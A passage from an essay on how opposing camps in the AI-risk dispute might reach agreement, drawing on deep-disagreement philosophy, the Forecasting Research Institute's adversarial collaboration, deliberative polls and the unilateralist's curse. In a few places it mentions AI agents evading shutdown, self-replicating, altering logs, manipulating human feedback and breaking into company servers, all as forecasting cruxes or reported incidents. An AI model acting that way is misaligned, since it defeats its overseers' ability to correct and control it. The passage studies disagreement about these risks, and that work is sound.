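Fogelin's critics have several replies, and he anticipates one himself when he says that deep disagreements need not be common and that people's ways of life overlap. Someone who thinks it impious to conserve natural resources because the second coming is near may still be an expert on short-term leases. Likewise, the AI camps may differ profoundly about the burden of proof and still be able to settle how many people use a product each day, or whether a particular agent altered its logs.

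Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, argues that shared beliefs are usually a product of argument, not something people must have before they start. He observes that people have argued about abortion and quotas for years, some of them very well. In arguing, people discover weaknesses in their own position and strengths in the other one, and they shift their views. They can also negotiate a position they can live with while the argument goes on. Lugg doesn't claim that agreement is guaranteed, and he offers little evidence of how often it happens. But the AI debate has some examples, such as the changes of mind on both sides after the July incident.

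MacIntyre also allowed that a person could learn a rival tradition from inside, as one learns a first language, rather than by translating each claim into familiar terms. In Dryzek and Niemeyer's summary, reasoned exchange becomes possible when a tradition falls into crisis by its own standards and its adherents look elsewhere for help. For people who see AI as a normal technology, such a crisis might be a catastrophe that came without visible precursors. For the other camp, it might be many years of very capable systems staying under control, and only this second crisis would leave everyone able to discuss it. MacIntyre also noted that ethicists who disagree about the foundations of morality often agree about practical cases.

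Other philosophers have narrowed the thesis. Larry Wright separates the modest claim that argument cannot resolve some disputes from the more radical claim that they are beyond rational resolution. In *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, Godden discusses cases, mostly Wittgenstein's own, in which he thinks reason helps to resolve deep disagreements. Richard Feldman replied to Fogelin that two people who cannot settle a question can both rationally suspend judgement. Henderson (2020) argues that this reply depends on one reading of Fogelin, and that another reading, centred on the role of common ground, is also worth engaging with. Suspending judgement has a more practical drawback for a negotiator, because a developer who suspends judgement about the danger still has to decide whether to start the training run.

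The claim that argument fails altogether seems too strong for disputes about AI. Still, a convener should expect that argument won't settle some parts of the dispute, especially who has to prove what, and should not hold up the whole agreement over them.

### Agreement without convergence

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo et al., 2025) argues that much of the AI safety field has chosen the wrong aim. It rejects what it calls the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that rational people who talked for long enough under ideal conditions would end up with the same ethics. Yudkowsky made an influential proposal of this kind in 2004, suggesting that AI should pursue what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". This approach treats existing disagreements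 as mistakes that better thinking would remove, a general attitude that Scott Alexander calls "mistake theory".

Leibo and colleagues describe societies as quilts, in which conventions, norms and institutions stitch together groups that never come to share values. Their example is a legislature, where members of opposing parties may disagree about nearly everything and still pass laws, because they share an understanding of how legislators should behave and colleagues sanction those who break the rules. In their account, stability also depends on spreading power among many centres, so the main danger they see in advanced AI is that one actor or close coalition gains overwhelming power, whatever its values are.

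Leibo and colleagues doubt that a shared wish to survive is a strong basis for agreement. Parties who all want to prevent human extinction can still disagree about which sacrifices are acceptable now and who should make them. Leibo and colleagues expect many initiatives to fail at this point, because each party hesitates in case the others don't join. An initiative that does start then faces free riders, who enjoy the reduced risk and leave the sacrifices to others. They also distrust long abstract arguments, in which small differences in the premises can produce very different conclusions. Simple arithmetic supports this concern. If an argument needs ten steps to hold and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole argument has about a 35% chance of holding. At 80% a step, it has about an 11% chance. The same arithmetic can mislead if there are several independent routes to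 a catastrophe, since refuting one would leave the others.

Leibo and colleagues' case against convergence is strongest for values, but the study of podcast guests found that disputes about existential risk come mostly from disagreements about causes and forecasts. The question of whether a given system can escape its developers' control has an answer, even if nobody agrees on it yet, and evidence can bring people closer to it. Leibo and colleagues rightly reply that communities also have different norms for what counts as evidence, but this does not show that all these norms are equally useful for predicting what a machine will do.

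The more serious objection is that an irreversible catastrophe would leave nobody to revise the arrangement that had failed. Conventions usually form through repeated trial, in which people try an arrangement, punish whoever breaks it, and try another when it fails. Leibo and colleagues consider a related worry, that AI systems might become powerful enough to manipulate or ignore human feedback. They answer that societies should build decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger under attack. This answer sets a goal without giving a method for reaching it, and it assumes that the feedback arrives in time.

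Defenders of the quilt can say that societies also learn from near misses, arguably including July's break-in at Hugging Face, and can adapt conventions from older dangerous technologies. How much this helps depends on whether small failures precede a large one. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this "continuity hypothesis", but many of their opponents doubt it. Choosing between shared conventions and shared conclusions therefore favors one side of that dispute. People who expect ample warning can let conventions develop, while people who expect little will want agreement on the danger itself, or at least terms that don't depend on lessons from experience.

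### A rule for choosing

If the dispute is about facts or causes, and a test could settle it before anyone has to act, it makes sense to aim for agreement on reasons. The first step is a smaller agreement, a meta-consensus about beliefs, on what to measure and whose measurements to trust. Compromising too early would be a mistake, because an estimate halfway between a true one and a false one is still wrong.

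If the dispute is about values, a convener should not wait for shared reasons. Dryzek and Niemeyer divide such disputes into three kinds. Where the parties have competing interests but no deep moral conflict, they probably already accept each other's values, and the convener's task is to bring out this acceptance, which their tactics hide. Where they have a deep moral conflict, as in Colorado, they need a stable agreement that both sets of values are legitimate. Where one side's identity involves denying the other's, any such agreement should remain open to challenge. The parties may later reach an overlapping consensus on a few principles, but a first deal should not depend on it.

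When the parties dispute both facts and values and the decision cannot wait, a modus vivendi is usually the realistic aim. Most questions about slowing or inspecting AI development seem to be of this kind. The parties can accept interim terms, continue to argue about the facts, and set a date to reconsider the terms in light of what they have learned. Before they sign, the convener should apply Rawls's test by asking each party what it would do if it gained a large lead. An agreement with a party that would walk away can still be worth signing, but the others should treat it as a way to gain time and decide in advance how to use that time.

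## Trying to change minds by argument

People usually can't agree on reasons unless somebody changes their mind, and a theorem suggests this should be fairly easy. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann considered two people who start with the same probabilities, learn different things, and revise their estimates by Bayes' rule. He proved that if their new estimates of an event are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

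Suppose two engineers both start at 50% that a model is unsafe. Each runs a separate test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. One test indicates danger, so the first engineer moves to 80%. The other test does not, so the second moves to 20%. They then tell each other only these two numbers. Each can work out what the other's test showed, and because the results cancel out, both return to 50%. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that people who keep announcing and revising their estimates in this way will agree after a finite number of rounds if there is only a finite amount to learn.

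If two people know each other's estimates and still disagree, at least one of the assumptions is false for them. They may have started with different probabilities. One of them may not be reasoning by Bayes' rule. Or one may doubt that the other's number is sincere or competently reached, and so learn very little from hearing it. Only departing from Bayes' rule is clearly a failure of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that different starting probabilities also need defending, because someone who keeps their own has to believe it was formed by a more reliable process than the other person's. Many people in the AI dispute seem to believe this about their own training.

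### Eight weeks of argument

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gave specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events) incentives to share persuasive arguments. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

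The institute's researchers designed a second study partly to test that objection. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance on questions or tests that could distinguish their views. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists from the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

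The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive, and most of them attended question sessions with outside experts. Everyone argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with a member of the other group, in which they summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

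The median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned. Little of this small convergence was due to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave the public and political response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were taking more interest than these participants had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more feasible. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. The largest rise was only 0.7 percentage points, from 0.4% to 1.1%, by someone who now took more seriously the possibility that an AI would not care about humans at all.

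One of four explanations that Rosenberg and colleagues considered for the lack of movement was that the two sides had not understood each other. At the end, they asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side, and found that the lists largely matched. The concerned participants knew, for example, that sceptics think it is very hard to kill everyone and distrust theory without real cases. The researchers call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because they judged the match themselves and did not ask participants during the project whether their opponents had understood them. Some participants complained that their opponents had not.

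A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the concerned group's own list of arguments opened with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and that the sceptics' version of the list left this out. One concerned participant thought the two groups disagreed here because sceptics multiply together the chances of each step towards extinction, while the concerned multiply the chances of each step towards survival. With five steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. A sceptic who missed this could summarise every other argument correctly and still not see why the concerned group's estimates of extinction risk are so high.

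### Measuring what would change a mind

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should be able to name events by 2030 that would bring their views closer together. Participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas for such events, called cruxes, and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would think a catastrophe was if the event happened. The researchers then worked out how likely participants would think a catastrophe was if the event did not happen.

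To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn about catastrophe from the answer. Call the catastrophe *U* and the event *Q*. The formula is:

Value of information = P(*Q*) × D[P(*U* given *Q*), P(*U*)] + P(not *Q*) × D[P(*U* given not *Q*), P(*U*)]

Here D[*a*, *b*] = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)), with logarithms to base 10. It measures how much accuracy a forecaster expects to gain by moving from an old estimate *b* to a new estimate *a*. The logarithms give weight to small probabilities, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

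In their example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. D is about 0.0080 in the first case and 0.0027 in the second, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. The most that any question could be worth to Alice is 0.217, the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Her question is worth about 2% of that.

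Alice's question would have ranked among the concerned group's best. Each participant's own most informative question was worth a median of about 5% of a crystal ball to the concerned and 10% to the sceptics. These shares are small, but nobody had applied the measure to such a dispute before, so it is hard to know what would count as large.

The answers to several popular questions would not have changed the median member's view of extinction in either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, whether the government would require tests before deployment, and whether AI would divide Democrats from Republicans. A convener who lets these questions fill the agenda should not expect to change anyone's view of extinction, although people may have other reasons to discuss them.

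For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried. The concerned would learn most if at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates, but the median sceptic would learn nothing from that. The researchers doubt that this is mere deference. Participants probably assumed that if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds, they had seen good evidence. They didn't assume the same about the other side's experts, which is one way Aumann's result can fail to apply.

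A second measure, the value of discrimination, shows how far two people expect an answer to narrow the gap between them. The best question on this measure was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources, and evade being switched off in the wild. The researchers illustrate it with a sceptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

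| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the finding is, so the researchers combined their odds into a single figure of about 22%. Weighted by that figure, this crux, the best from eight weeks of work, shrinks the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.7. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%, which they report as about 1.2 points.

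The table also shows that the gap narrows only if METR finds nothing. A worrying finding would drive Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Some sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance. On these forecasts, several quiet years would do more to bring the two camps together than the frightening incident that people often hope will unite them.

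### Why each side expects the other to come round

Alice's two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, average 20%, which is her current estimate. The two must match for anyone who reasons by Bayes' rule. If Alice expected the next few years to make her more worried on balance, she would already have a reason to raise her estimate today. She can expect to change her mind without knowing in which direction. By the same rule, a sceptic at 0.1% cannot consistently believe that they have more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because their possible future estimates would then average more than 0.1%.

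Yael and Blake each expect the other to move closer on average, though neither expects to move themselves. Yael thinks METR has a 31.5% chance of finding dangerous abilities. Blake's answer is 0.22% if METR finds them and 0.196% if it doesn't, so Yael expects Blake to end up at 0.315 × 0.22% + 0.685 × 0.196%, or 0.204%, slightly above Blake's present 0.20%. Blake puts the chance of finding them at 15%, and so expects Yael to end up at 21.1%, below Yael's present 22.9%.

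When both sides agree on what a piece of evidence would mean, each expects it to move the other's estimate towards its own. Let *p* be a worried person's probability of catastrophe and *q* a sceptic's lower one. Suppose both accept that a warning sign will appear with probability *a* if a catastrophe is coming and *b* if it is not. The worried person expects the sign with probability *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and the sceptic with probability *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, a difference of (*p* − *q*)(*a* − *b*). If *a* is larger than *b*, the sign would raise the sceptic's estimate, and the worried person thinks it more likely than the sceptic does. The worried person therefore expects the sceptic's estimate to rise, and by the same reasoning the sceptic expects the worried person's to fall. If *a* is smaller than *b*, the sign is reassuring and the worried person thinks it less likely, so the conclusion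 is the same.

The effect can be large with the starting estimates of 25% and 0.1%. Suppose the sign has a 50% chance of appearing before a catastrophe and a 5% chance otherwise. The worried person then expects the sceptic's estimate to double to about 0.2%, and the sceptic expects the worried person's estimate to fall to about 18%.

Both sides can therefore start a dialogue confident that the facts will persuade the other. This is reasonable, but it makes disappointment likely. If one side hasn't changed its mind after two months, the other may conclude that it is stubborn or dishonest, though perhaps no new evidence has arrived. It may help if a convener asks both sides at the start how much they expect the other's views to change, and by when.

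The result no longer holds if the two sides disagree about what the evidence would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a year of worldwide economic growth above 15% before 2070. Ten participants thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Both groups included people who held each of the first two views. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it. The median concerned participant put the chance of such growth at 43% and the median sceptic at 2%, but learning whether it happened would probably drive many pairs of concerned and sceptical participants further apart.

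### Disagreeing about when, and about how to reason

The third explanation was that the groups differed about the long run, and here they turned out to be closer than their headline numbers suggest. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median concerned participant). The researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes caused by AI, namely extinction, the loss of half the population, or a severe fall in how people rate their own lives. These are the median estimates:

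| Period | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures don't add up to their total because each is a separate median. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450 and three of the eleven sceptics said never. Sceptics thought that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

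Some of this agreement comes from widening the definition, and a shared worry about the year 2700 doesn't help anyone decide whether to approve a training run now. Still, the agreement shows that "sceptic" is a misleading label for many of these people. One of them thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Someone who believes that could support inspections without changing their estimate of the risk.

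The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview that extends beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that complicated predictions usually fail. The concerned started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would survive alongside something more intelligent.

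Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this is a difference in worldview. One said it would be only if the concerned group also trusted long arguments on other subjects, and that trusting them only about AI may be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record supports their opponents. A third thought this did not excuse the failure to persuade. This reader argued that failing to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records to raise their estimates even to 1% or 2% is strong evidence that the argument is weak, and that the concerned group has more to lose by admitting this because the cause gives their lives meaning.

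That last criticism has some force, but it assumes that the superforecasters' record extends to this kind of question. Most evidence of forecasting skill comes from political questions that resolve within two years, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods. The study's design also made participants less likely to change their minds. The researchers chose people because they disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already been through one tournament without being persuaded.

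Participants may also have been poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several later lowered them because politicians had started to pay attention. When asked how likely catastrophe would be if two AI disasters of increasing size happened, the concerned group gave a median estimate of 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour. Cruxes are therefore people's guesses about how they will react, and a convener should ask for them more than once.

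### The forecasts and later events

Most of the 2023 questions resolve in 2030, but there is some early evidence. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and specialists expected 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. This is only weak evidence about who is right about 2100, because it is one question and the specialists were not the same people as the concerned group of 2023. But it does count against the sceptics' general expectation that technology takes longer than enthusiasts think.

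The METR question is harder to judge. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 resembles part of what the question describes, but it resolves positively only if evaluators conclude that models have all three abilities, in real conditions or close simulations. Cotra thought agents would probably be able to keep a hidden deployment running within six months, which implies she didn't think they could do so yet. Still, with four years left, the median sceptic's 1% looks much too low, and the concerned group's 25% may also be too low.

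Reactions to the July events also resemble what participants had predicted of themselves. One sceptic wrote in 2023 that models might only barely have the three abilities, and that a positive finding would lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Some of the concerned participants thought such a finding would make them *less* worried, because it would show that evaluators could detect the danger in time. Kapoor and Narayanan, who were not in the study, drew similar reassurance from the July events.

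Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that people may read the same question differently. Given a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who already expects danger will imagine a system defying a government, while someone who doesn't will imagine an incident that only technically counts as resistance. More careful wording helps, but the two sides will probably still argue about whether an actual event was the one they had in mind. It is better for them to argue beforehand about which specific examples would count.

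### Where minds did move

Other audiences have proved easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event.

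Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. The effect depended heavily on how much they had heard before:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
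| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The obvious explanation is that newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time, while experts had little left to learn. This would also explain why the forecasters of 2023 hardly moved, since all the sceptics had already spent months on the subject in the tournament. But the survey is weak evidence. The speaker and the moderator wrote it up themselves, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and there was no comparison group. People may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll, and newcomers may feel it most. The experts' apparent move in the other direction comes from two people. Newcomers also became more confident after about an hour, which may not be a good sign, since they had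 heard only one advocate and a moderator.

Kestin and Soares measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the change may not have lasted. A 2024 study of conspiracy theories is a better test of whether argument can have a lasting effect. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Each person then had a short written conversation with an AI model instructed to argue against the theory. Belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

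A fall from 25% to 20% is also a fall of a fifth, so the concerned forecasters moved about as far in relative terms, but for different reasons. The model answered the particular evidence each believer had given, often with facts the believer did not know, and the claims were about events that had already happened. The forecasters had no such facts to give each other about 2100. When a concerned participant explained why an AI might seek power, a sceptic could follow every step and still reply that arguments of this kind usually fail. Three of the six concerned participants who did move were responding to the fact that governments and the public had begun to take notice of the risk.

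Scientists in an adversarial collaboration agree on an experiment, run it and see the result, which is another advantage the forecasters lacked. In 2023 the two groups agreed on some tests, but the results were not due for seven years. Their eight weeks of discussion therefore took place without the evidence that both sides had said would matter most.

A convener should therefore expect argument to work best on people who are new to the subject, such as legislators, church officials or union members, and should make sure they hear more than one side. With people who have argued about AI for years, time is probably better spent agreeing on what evaluators should test in the next six months and what each possible result would mean. The parties can also tie promises to those results without anyone changing their mind first.

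## Choosing who takes part and running the discussion

People can have a claim to take part in talks about AI because they can act alone in ways that affect everyone, as a developer does when it releases a model. Many more people have no such power but can have a claim because they would have to live with the results. If talks leave out the people with power, there may be nobody to carry out the terms. The public also has little reason to accept an outcome reached without the people exposed to the risk.

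### The power to act alone

Suppose five developers are each considering a project that would do more harm than good. All five want what is best for the world, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the project worthwhile. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* and compared it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. When anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate in the group, even if the average estimate is sensible.

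The same arithmetic applies when anyone can block a good proposal. If an inspection scheme needs all five developers to sign, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the scheme fails 41% of the time. A convener who gives everyone a veto therefore replaces one problem with another. A majority vote does much better than either:

| Rule for five developers | Harmful project goes ahead | Worthwhile project fails |
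|---|---|---|
| Any one may proceed | 41% | 0.001% |
| Majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All must consent | 0.001% | 41% |

These figures assume that the developers make their mistakes independently. But real developers read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and face similar commercial pressure. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, each rule would go wrong 10% of the time and voting would not help. Their mistakes probably overlap in part, which is a reason to include people who were trained elsewhere and have no stake in the project.

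Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers can share their information before deciding. A developer that can't do so can consider what being the only one in favour would imply, and require a higher expected benefit before acting. Or all the developers can defer to a law or a vote even if they still think it mistaken, a policy the philosophers sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". An obvious objection is that deference would have stopped people such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may be more likely to remember lone actors who turned out to be right than those who did damage, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders.

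If only those able to carry out a project can vote, a company that gave up the necessary research because it seemed too dangerous loses its vote, and the remaining voters are more optimistic as a group. There is also a case for excluding a party that wants to vote but won't accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues leave both questions open. For AI, it seems sensible to give a vote to organisations that could have built frontier models but chose not to, and to require every voter to promise to accept the outcome.

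### Exposure to the risk

A convener cannot invite everyone a catastrophe would harm and has to find representatives instead. One way is to invite the leaders of organised groups, but it is often unclear whom these leaders speak for. Trade union members can vote an official out, while the head of an AI safety group may answer mainly to donors and a board. Catholics recognise a bishop's office, but many of them may disagree with him about AI. It can also be unclear who speaks for a company when its leaders take opposing positions, as OpenAI's have.

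It helps to distinguish the authority to describe a group's views from the authority to commit the group. A union researcher may know what members fear but be unable to promise anything, while a chief executive can promise an inspection without knowing what the staff think. A convener can ask each representative who could replace them and what they can agree to without getting approval.

Random selection avoids part of the problem. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* defines a citizens' assembly as a group of randomly sampled members of the public who reflect the population's demographic make-up, examine an issue and recommend policies. Members speak only for themselves, and the case for listening to them is that, as a group, they resemble the population. Fortune (2023) reports that the OECD had documented close to 600 deliberations with randomly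 selected members over 20 years, including the Irish assemblies that preceded referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion.

An assembly chosen by lottery resembles the public only imperfectly. People can decline the invitation, and those who accept may be more interested in politics or more worried about AI. Unless organisers reserve places for small groups, a random sample of 40 people has a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. A national lottery also leaves out foreigners, although an AI catastrophe would harm them too. An assembly cannot commit a company to anything, so its recommendations matter only if the people with power have agreed beforehand to respond to them.

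### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample of the population and invite respondents to a discussion that often lasts a weekend. They compare those who attend with those who stay away, to see whether the two groups started with different views. They usually pay participants, so that people who can't afford to give up a weekend can also come.

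Participants receive a briefing with the main options and the arguments for and against each. An advisory committee that includes people on opposing sides checks it for balance. This check could be the hardest step in a poll on existential risk, because some people would object to any briefing that gave a probability of extinction, and others would object to any that left it out. The committee might have to print both objections, since participants also need to understand the dispute about what counts as evidence.

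The organisers then randomly assign participants to small discussion groups, typically of ten to fifteen people. A moderator keeps the discussion going, draws out quiet members and offers no opinions. Each group chooses questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and the experts answer them in front of everyone. At the end, participants retake the original survey in private. They don't have to reach a consensus or vote in front of the group.

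A control group answers both surveys without taking part in the deliberation. Suppose support for compulsory inspections rises from 50% to 65% among participants, but also rises from 50% to 60% in the control group because AI agents broke into another company's servers between the surveys. The deliberation then accounts for only five of the fifteen points. AI is in the news every week, so a poll without a control group is weak evidence of how deliberating changes opinions.

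A citizens' assembly follows similar steps but usually meets for longer and ends by voting on recommendations. A negotiator can do more with a recommendation than with a survey, but members who have to produce a common text may feel pressure to hide their doubts.

### Deliberations about AI

In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and a group of companies including Microsoft, PayPal and Oracle asked members of the public in India and the United States how people should use AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports a representative sample of 503 people. Sulots describes an earlier Meta forum on chatbots that surveyed 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States before and after they deliberated.

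Another deliberative poll on AI, in India, began with a survey of 1,068 people. Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* that respondents were most excited about using AI to find information and least excited about using it for social interaction. The deliberating and control groups had 570 people in total, of whom 271 completed the survey afterwards. If people who disliked the discussion were less likely to complete this last survey, the remaining answers would overstate how far deliberation had persuaded people.

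Also in November 2025, the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss university, held an assembly of 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland, alongside a survey of 734 residents. The centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) contains 20 proposals from the members. The centre noted that people used AI heavily while worrying about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. Forty people can produce good proposals, but they are too small a sample to measure public opinion precisely. Even with perfect random sampling, a 50% result among 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, compared with about 4 points among 503.

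These exercises show that ordinary people will give time to questions about AI. A negotiator can learn less from them about existential risk, because the companies' forum covered how people should use agents and where users see most value in them, on the assumption that companies will build them. Choosing the questions in this way settles part of the dispute before the discussion starts. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) found several unspoken assumptions shared by ten public-input projects that OpenAI had funded, and they suggest looking outside the technology industry for forms of participation. If a safety group and a developer convened an assembly together, they could at least let its members reject the options on the agenda.

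### Groups that become more extreme

Discussion can also make a dispute worse. Cass Sunstein popularised the finding that like-minded people tend to hold a more extreme version of their original view after discussing an issue together. Psychologists call this group polarization. One cause is that members hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour. Another is that people want to be seen as good members of the group, so when they learn where the others stand, they move further in that direction.

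In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie gathered about 60 people in Colorado into small groups, each made up only of liberals from Boulder or only of conservatives from Colorado Springs. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the liberals were on average more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their private answers, and views within each group had become more alike.

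A group is sometimes right to reach a more extreme view than its members held separately. If two engineers both start out 50% confident in a claim and get independent test results that each justify a move to 80%, together they should be about 94% confident. But the group makes a mistake if several members have read the same essay and it treats their agreement as independent confirmation. A company's safety team and a campaign against AI could each make this mistake.

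The deliberative poll has several features that should counter polarization. Members have mixed views, the briefing covers both sides, moderators ask for missing arguments, and private surveys weaken the pressure to conform. Kim Strandberg and colleagues tested some of these features in Finland by putting like-minded people into discussion groups, some with a facilitator and rules and some without. Only the groups without them polarized. This suggests that good moderation can help prevent polarization even when everyone in the group agrees.

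The largest body of evidence comes from 21 deliberative polls that Robert Luskin, Fishkin and two colleagues analysed. Across 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue, they found no routine or strong tendency for groups to polarize. Fishkin invented the method, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but the number of cases is reassuring. Citizens' assemblies vary more in design, and Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) note in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* that research on them has found both polarizing and homogenizing effects.

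Like-minded groups are still useful because, as Sunstein accepts, people with little power may need to work out among themselves what they want before facing confident opponents. A union whose members have never discussed AI might meet alone first and then join a mixed group.

### Who gets heard

A group can avoid polarization and still listen to some members more than others. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that calls for calm, reasoned discussion favour people already used to talking that way, who tend to be educated, well-off, white and male. She cited research on American juries, in which such people spoke more and became foreman more often. Others may have equally good reasons that the group doesn't take seriously. Sanders proposed giving more weight to testimony, in which people tell their own story without having to present it as an argument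 about the common good.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that norms of dispassionate speech lead listeners to dismiss anger, and that discussion should make room for greeting, rhetoric and storytelling. She also defended activists who refuse to talk with the powerful, because an agenda that takes existing institutions for granted may exclude what the activists want to change.

The objection applies well to the AI dispute. A discussion about probabilities and training runs suits people who discuss them at work. A content moderator who has watched violent videos for a living, or an illustrator who has lost commissions, may have no estimate of what will happen by 2100. And if an AI safety advocate says they are frightened, listeners may take the fear as a sign of poor judgement.

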